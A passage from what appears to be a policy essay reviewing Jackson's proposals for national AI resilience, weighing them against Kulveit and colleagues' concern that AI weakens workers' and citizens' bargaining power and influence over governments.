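The argument is therefore strong only if AI causes almost as much harm as good. That may explain why the American and Chinese strategies Jackson reviews mention risks but don't treat managing them as a source of national advantage. National advantage is also an awkward motive for building resilience, which works best when every country has it. A country that wants to be more resilient than its rivals may keep a software fix to itself, and an attack on an unprotected rival can then spread back to the country that withheld the fix.

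Some of Jackson's recommendations would preserve human capacity. He wants power and water companies to keep manual operating methods, even if these cost more, and he wants people to check AI output before making important decisions. A competitive company has reason to train staff for an AI outage if the outage would cost more than the training.

That reason doesn't apply to bargaining power. By a measure like Jackson's, an electricity company becomes more resilient if AI lets it keep running while its engineers strike. For Kulveit and colleagues, the engineers' weaker bargaining position is part of the harm. Jackson acknowledges that he leaves out how benefits and costs are distributed, so a country could do very well by his measure while most of its citizens lost influence.

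He does count unrest over lost jobs as a harm. But a government that wants only to avoid unrest can give people more influence, pay them to stay calm, or watch them more closely, and competition favours whichever is cheapest. Competition would favour giving people influence if countries where people could object to bad decisions corrected more of their mistakes than other countries did. That may well be true while people still notice mistakes that AI misses. If people stop noticing such mistakes, a government will need a reason other than competitiveness to keep listening to them.
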